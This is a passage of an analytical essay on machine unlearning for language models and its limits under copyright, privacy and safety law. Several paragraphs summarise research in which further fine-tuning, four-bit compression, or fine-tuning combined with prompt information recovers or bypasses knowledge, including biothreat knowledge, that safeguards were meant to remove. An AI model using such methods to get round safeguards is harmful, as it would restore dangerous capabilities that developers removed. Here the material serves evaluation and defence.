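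Their objection applies to part of the evidence in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Before unlearning, the language model Yi-6B predicted 78.9 percent of the tokens in the forget set correctly. The harshest single unlearning treatment lowered this to 60.3 percent, and further training brought it back to 76.9 percent. But that training used the forget set, which would also raise the score of a model that had never seen that data. In another run, 100 successive unlearning requests lowered accuracy to 0.1 percent, and further training raised it to 80.8 percent. This is above the original score, which suggests that the model had learned something new.

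The more useful finding in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* concerns the cases where relearning failed. With a higher learning rate, which means larger changes to the parameters at each step, accuracy on the forget set stayed around 2 percent after relearning. Accuracy on the retain set, which had been 65.5 percent, also stayed around 2 percent, so the method had wrecked the whole model. The version of the paper accepted at ICML 2026 calls forgetting that is both irreversible and confined to its target "exceptionally challenging", and reports one case that seems to achieve it.

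Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran the experiment that best answers Feng and colleagues. They took image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch and had them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, accuracy on those pictures was around 50 percent, about the same as for a model retrained without them. They then trained the unlearned and retrained models further on only the retain set, which excludes the forgotten pictures. With several of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 percent, while the retrained model stayed at about 50. The extra training could not have taught the models these pictures, so the information must have survived unlearning.

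The test works only with unusual pictures, because a retrained classifier recognizes an ordinary aeroplane anyway. Classifying small photographs is also very different from writing text. Still, the experiment has two controls that most language-model studies lack: a properly retrained model, and further training that leaves out the forgotten material.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) note in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that simple further training can bring back erased concepts even when nobody is trying to recover them, and businesses routinely adapt models in this way. Developers also compress models to run on cheaper hardware. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, cites a 2024 experiment in which storing each parameter in only four bits restored a substantial part of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. A test of the full-size model is therefore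 weak evidence about the compressed version that people use.

### Damage to other knowledge

Siddiqui and colleagues could use how far each method had moved a model's parameters from their original values to predict which methods would resist relearning. The methods that moved them furthest resisted best, but their models also did worst on ordinary test pictures. This is one form of Mismatch 5, that unlearning can have unintended consequences. Cooper and colleagues warn that removing or suppressing one set of facts may change a model's answers about others that seem unrelated, and that nobody can reliably predict which.

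Benchmarks check for damage only in areas chosen beforehand. TOFU's utility score, for example, covers the remaining invented authors, some real authors and general facts about the world. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead generated new questions to search for harmless knowledge that a model had lost. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7 percent of the test questions, all of which the original model could answer. Standard benchmarks had shown no severe loss, so a stable benchmark score is poor evidence that a method affected only its target. The 98.7 percent is the highest figure from a search for failures, and it doesn't mean that unlearned models fail at nearly everything.

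### Has the forecast held?

Cooper and colleagues think technical solutions for unlearning are unlikely to improve significantly "anytime soon". The best results since their paper have come from intervening before the model learns the material, or from training a new model afterwards.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter deliberately removed too much, dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of the pretraining set. A more selective version, in which a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents, took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

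The filtered models scored low on WMDP's biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities on the tests used. More importantly, they withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This test is harsher than most relearning experiments because the text taught the models the subject they lacked. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

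Even the unfiltered model got only about half of the WMDP biology questions right, so nobody knows how filtering would work on a much more capable model. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues had argued. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering combined with other safeguards, withstood an attack that used both further training and information in the prompt.

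Filtering does little to refute the forecast, because it amounts to retraining from scratch without a whole topic, and Cooper and colleagues never doubted that this removes the data. It does weaken their concern about where to draw the line around a topic, at least for developers who can accept losing 8 percent of their documents.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, is a better candidate because it starts from a finished model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Judged by its outputs, this should be ideal unlearning, but a few steps of further training undid it, which is a clear case of Mismatch 3. When they instead trained a new model, with random starting parameters, to imitate an unlearned one, it learned the wanted abilities but not the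 unwanted ones. Their practical version adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model, then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. This also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. It takes more computation than a quick adjustment to the parameters, but Lee and colleagues point out that developers already distil models for other reasons.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (April 2026) also uses noise. Its method repeatedly blends the model's parameters with random ones, which moves them back towards their untrained state. It aims to make relearning take as long as possible, which is a weaker goal than removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier method designed to hinder further training, and recovered as much accuracy from the unlearned model as from the original.

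So the forecast has held up well for quick changes to a finished model, but less well where developers are willing to pay for distillation. It is hard to score more exactly because "significantly" and "soon" have no thresholds, and these experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Siddiqui and colleagues offer a usable threshold. After the same further training, an unlearned model should do no better on the forget set than a retrained one, and its accuracy on other data should not fall. A method that met this standard for facts learned in pretraining would prove the forecast wrong. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports one case of targeted, seemingly irreversible forgetting, which may be a first step toward such a method.

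## Matching the claim to copyright, privacy and safety rules

A developer can delete exactly the data it meant to, confirm the result with good tests, and still break the law, because the law may require something else. Cooper and colleagues argue that general claims about compliance are likely to be wrong for this reason, and that researchers need to evaluate a particular method against a particular rule. They examine US copyright, privacy and safety.

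### Copyright in the outputs

US copyright protects original expression, such as the wording of a paragraph or the drawing of a character, but not facts or ideas. An output can infringe if it copies protected expression and is "substantially similar" to the original. Judges have no formula for substantial similarity, and Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the test differs between federal appeals courts. The Ninth Circuit combines an objective comparison with the response of an ordinary observer, while the Second Circuit has asked how much the defendant took of what pleases "lay listeners".

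No program can apply such tests reliably, so a developer can't train a model to avoid all infringing outputs and only those. Whether copying a colour scheme matters can depend on the work. A method that suppresses copies of one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss copies of another.

Fair use makes this harder. This defence permits some copying, for example in parody or criticism, and depends partly on what someone does with the copy and how that affects the market for the original. A model usually has no information about either. The same drawing of Spiderman could illustrate a satirical article or decorate a pirated T-shirt. A filter that blocks the character blocks both uses, and deleting pictures of him from the training data may prevent both lawful and unlawful uses. Cooper and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can distinguish fair use from infringement, which they note is difficult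 for courts too.

Retraining from scratch does not settle where an output came from. This matters when an artist sues, because the artist must prove copying, and independent creation is a defence. Suppose a model generates a picture very like the artist's, the developer retrains it without that picture, and the new model still generates something similar. The developer could argue that the artist's work made no difference, but Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The remaining data may include duplicates, fan art or other works derived from the original, so the new model could still have learned the artist's expression from them.

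If the retrained model does not generate the picture, the artist has somewhat better evidence, but it is still weak because chance affects every training run. Suppose three in ten training runs on the full dataset yield a model that reproduces the picture. Even if the artist's work had no influence, a single run without it would have a seven in ten chance of not reproducing the picture. The parties would have to compare many runs of each kind, which nobody can afford for a large model. The problem matters most when the resemblance is loose, because independent creation can't plausibly explain a model reproducing whole pages of a novel word for word.

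### Whether the model itself is a copy

Cooper and colleagues leave open whether a model's parameters can themselves be a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper, who both helped write the critique, took up the question in 2026. If the parameters legally contain a copy of a novel, they explain, creating the model is direct infringement, and so is downloading it to a company's server, even if the model never outputs a line of the book. The developer might still have a fair use defence, but it would have made a copy even if it suppressed the model's outputs.

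Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a High Court judge found that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted on Barry Sookman's blog, 2025). *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) describes the ruling as Britain's first court decision on generative AI and copyright. A week later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court found that OpenAI's ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, which had also appeared in its outputs.

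The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty had argued that a model is an infringing copy "as soon as it is made", because of how the developer trained it, whereas the German case concerned particular lyrics that users could get out of the model. The British position may change. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty had won permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point that a High Court judge said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, expected the Court of Appeal to hear the case in November 2026.

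According to Lemley and Cooper, US courts have not yet decided the question, although they have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in model weights a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a "functional approach" instead and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. They think this is the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants, including Meta and Anthropic, in several of the cases they discuss, but had no clients as of July 2026.

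If they are right, a model might no longer legally count as containing a copy of a book once suppression keeps users from easily extracting it, even though the text is still encoded in the model's parameters. Courts would then have to decide what "straightforward" means and, for an open-weight model, whether extraction after relearning counts.

Some complaints concern the training itself. Lemley and Cooper cite two 2025 rulings by federal judges in California that training language models on copyrighted works was fair use, although one of the judges stressed that the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of market harm. A Delaware judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from its competitor Thomson Reuters. An appeals court upheld the finding of infringement in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson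 Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). If training was unlawful, retraining without the works can end their influence on the model but cannot undo the copying.

A copyright problem can lie entirely outside a model's parameters, as the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) shows. The Hungarian publisher Like Company complains that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in answers. Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on these articles. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), adds that in his view an EU exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works.

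The chatbot's answers raise a separate issue, because Gemini can search the web, retrieve a news article and use it in a reply. Szpunar advises that this may infringe the publisher's rights. That depends on whether the chatbot got access unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, and on whether the answer merely reports facts or recognizably reuses the article's expression, so that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is liable if such use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken suitable measures to counter that use credibly and effectively.

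Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the adviser's opinion as bad news for Google, though the opinion favours developers on training. It does not bind the court, which will rule later. Retraining Gemini without Like Company's articles would not help here, because the chatbot would fetch them again from the web. Google would have to change what the chatbot retrieves or how it uses that material.

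AI developers also reassure musicians that "we can always take it back out later", according to Houghton (2026) in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, an article on the trade site Hypebot. The article names no company, so nobody can check the promise against a product. The promise could mean that the developer will leave a song out of its next model, retrain the current one, or block outputs that resemble the song. In the article, Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy warns that a contract to remove works from future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. Castle's website argues for consent and licence fees before training, but his warning is right whatever one thinks of the fees. Houghton also suggests that true removal is not yet feasible, which goes too far because a company can retrain without the song. A musician could ask for a contract that says when the company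 will retrain and when it will withdraw the old model.

### Deletion, disclosure and inference

In privacy law, the right method depends on what the person objects to. If they never agreed to the use of their data, removal is the right remedy. According to Cooper and colleagues, it may not matter if the model can still infer things about the person, provided the inferences come from data that a company processed with proper consent. But someone has to decide what to delete. A woman's request might cover only portraits of her, or also family photographs, or every picture with her in the background.

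Suppression may be enough for someone who only wants a chatbot to stop giving out their address, but the filter may need to keep a record of the address to block it. A company that has to delete the data and block it may therefore not be able to do both. Cooper and colleagues point to an earlier case in which Facebook tried to stop the spread of intimate images shared without consent by asking people to upload those images to a tool it hosted.

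California's privacy regulators treat an inference about someone as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile. A company can delete an inference it has stored. But if the model would draw the inference only after a user supplied enough details, there is no record to delete, so suppressing the answer is more suitable. A false inference can also invade someone's privacy, so a test that counts only correct answers would miss some of the harm.

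The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, with one possible extension of another 45. The paper mistakenly gives the limit as 45 business days, extendable to 90. Forty-five business days are nine weeks, so the paper overstates the initial deadline by at least 18 days. The shorter deadline strengthens the paper's argument, because it makes retraining a large model for each request even less realistic.

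Cooper and colleagues say that suppression most closely resembles the "right to be forgotten", which they trace to a 2019 ruling on Google by the EU's Court of Justice. But the court had already established the right to have search results delisted in 2014, when a Spaniard objected to links to old newspaper notices about his debts. Google had to stop showing those links in searches for his name, although the notices could stay online. The 2019 ruling was about where delisting had to apply, and it required delisting on the EU versions of the search engine but not worldwide.

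Both rulings support the claim that hiding information can satisfy a legal duty even if the information remains at the source. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because Google linked to someone else's page, while an AI developer controls the model that encodes the data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has since concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in its training set, or obtain it through prompts, using any means reasonably likely to be used. This test is stricter than checking whether a chatbot normally gives out the data. For an open-weight model, a regulator could reasonably ask whether further training, as well as prompts, could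 recover the data.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 distinguished removal from suppression. A developer that found sensitive data, such as health records, in its training data or model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to suppress the data by preventing the model from using it in outputs and keeping the data from third parties. A developer that relied on suppression would need to show why removal was too burdensome.

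In the United States, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (*Forget Me Not?*, 2026) build on the critique and recommend unlearning as a partial remedy. They want regulators to match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning up to "algorithmic disgorgement" (deleting a whole model). They also advise companies to use exact or certified methods for legally significant requests and lighter filters for daily safety. This is sensible for a company that planned for deletion before training. But exact removal from a finished language model means retraining it, so the recommended combination may not be available when a regulator intervenes.

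### Safety and the user's own knowledge

The Seoul Summit report says that machine unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including some that could help people make bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. Cooper and colleagues criticize this passage.

"Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think" accepts that developers can remove some dangerous material, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. For illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, removal may be necessary regardless of what the model outputs. But most dangerous knowledge is as hard to isolate in the data as Spiderman is. A student can, for example, derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary high school chemistry course.

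Mismatch 4 concerns how people use a model's answers, because a harmless answer can serve a harmful purpose. Suppose someone has a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't understand one step. The model explains an ordinary chemical reaction, as it might for any student, and the user now understands that step. Whether the answer was dangerous depended on what the user already knew. The benefits of an answer also depend on what happens after the model gives it. A model may propose a molecule for a new drug, but only laboratory work and human trials can establish that it is safe to take.

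This argument is a convincing reason not to rely on unlearning alone. It is a much weaker reason not to use unlearning at all, because it applies equally to filters, refusal training and chemistry textbooks. The policies at issue also didn't require a model to be useless to every possible criminal. A US executive order, since rescinded, was concerned with models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons. An unlearning method could considerably reduce the help a model gives non-experts and still leave an expert with a useful answer. To show that a method does this, a developer would need to test how much further people of different skill levels get with the model than without it, which a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't measure.

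The Seoul report also made a modest claim when it said unlearning "can help", which is compatible with the paper's view that unlearning has limited uses. The criticism of the word "remove" is stronger, because the methods in question often only suppress what they are meant to remove.

### Who decides what counts as best efforts

Cooper and colleagues end with five recommendations:

1. Treat unlearning as one tool among several, alongside measures such as licences and acceptable use policies.
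2. Evaluate each method for a specific legal or policy purpose.
3. Look at the whole system, including its filters, and not only at the model.
4. Set reasonable expectations, and judge developers by their best efforts.
5. Give up the hope of a model that can do "everything but X".

The last recommendation draws on the computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", the mistaken belief that engineers can build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones. The paper gives the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but also can't do much besides make toast.

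"Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think" criticizes researchers and companies for implying that unlearning comes with a guarantee. No safeguard does, and the paper calls for reasonable efforts without asking developers to abandon unlearning. The criticism of implied guarantees matters most for deletion, because "we removed your data" is a factual claim that a developer can get wrong. Safety discussions already deal in degrees of risk, so a policymaker learns little from hearing that a method is imperfect unless it is compared with the alternatives.

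The worry that a best-efforts standard suits the authors' employers is harder to dismiss. In the paper's fairly demanding example of good conduct, the company removes specific training data and suppresses related information before it asks for leniency. But the authors leave judges and policymakers to define "reasonable", and a company will usually know much more than a regulator about what it could have done. Best efforts are also not a general defence under existing law. A US court can find that a company infringed copyright without intending to, although good faith may affect the damages.

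European law sets a tougher version of the standard. In the 2019 Google case, the court accepted measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users from reaching the delisted links. Szpunar similarly asks for measures that are credible and effective. The measures don't have to be perfect in either case, but the company has to show that they work, and showing that it tried is not enough.

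A developer that keeps no record of where its data came from, and saves no earlier version of the model, can later say truthfully that removal is infeasible. If regulators consider only what is reasonable after a complaint arrives, they reward that lack of preparation. A fairer standard would also cover the developer's choices before training.
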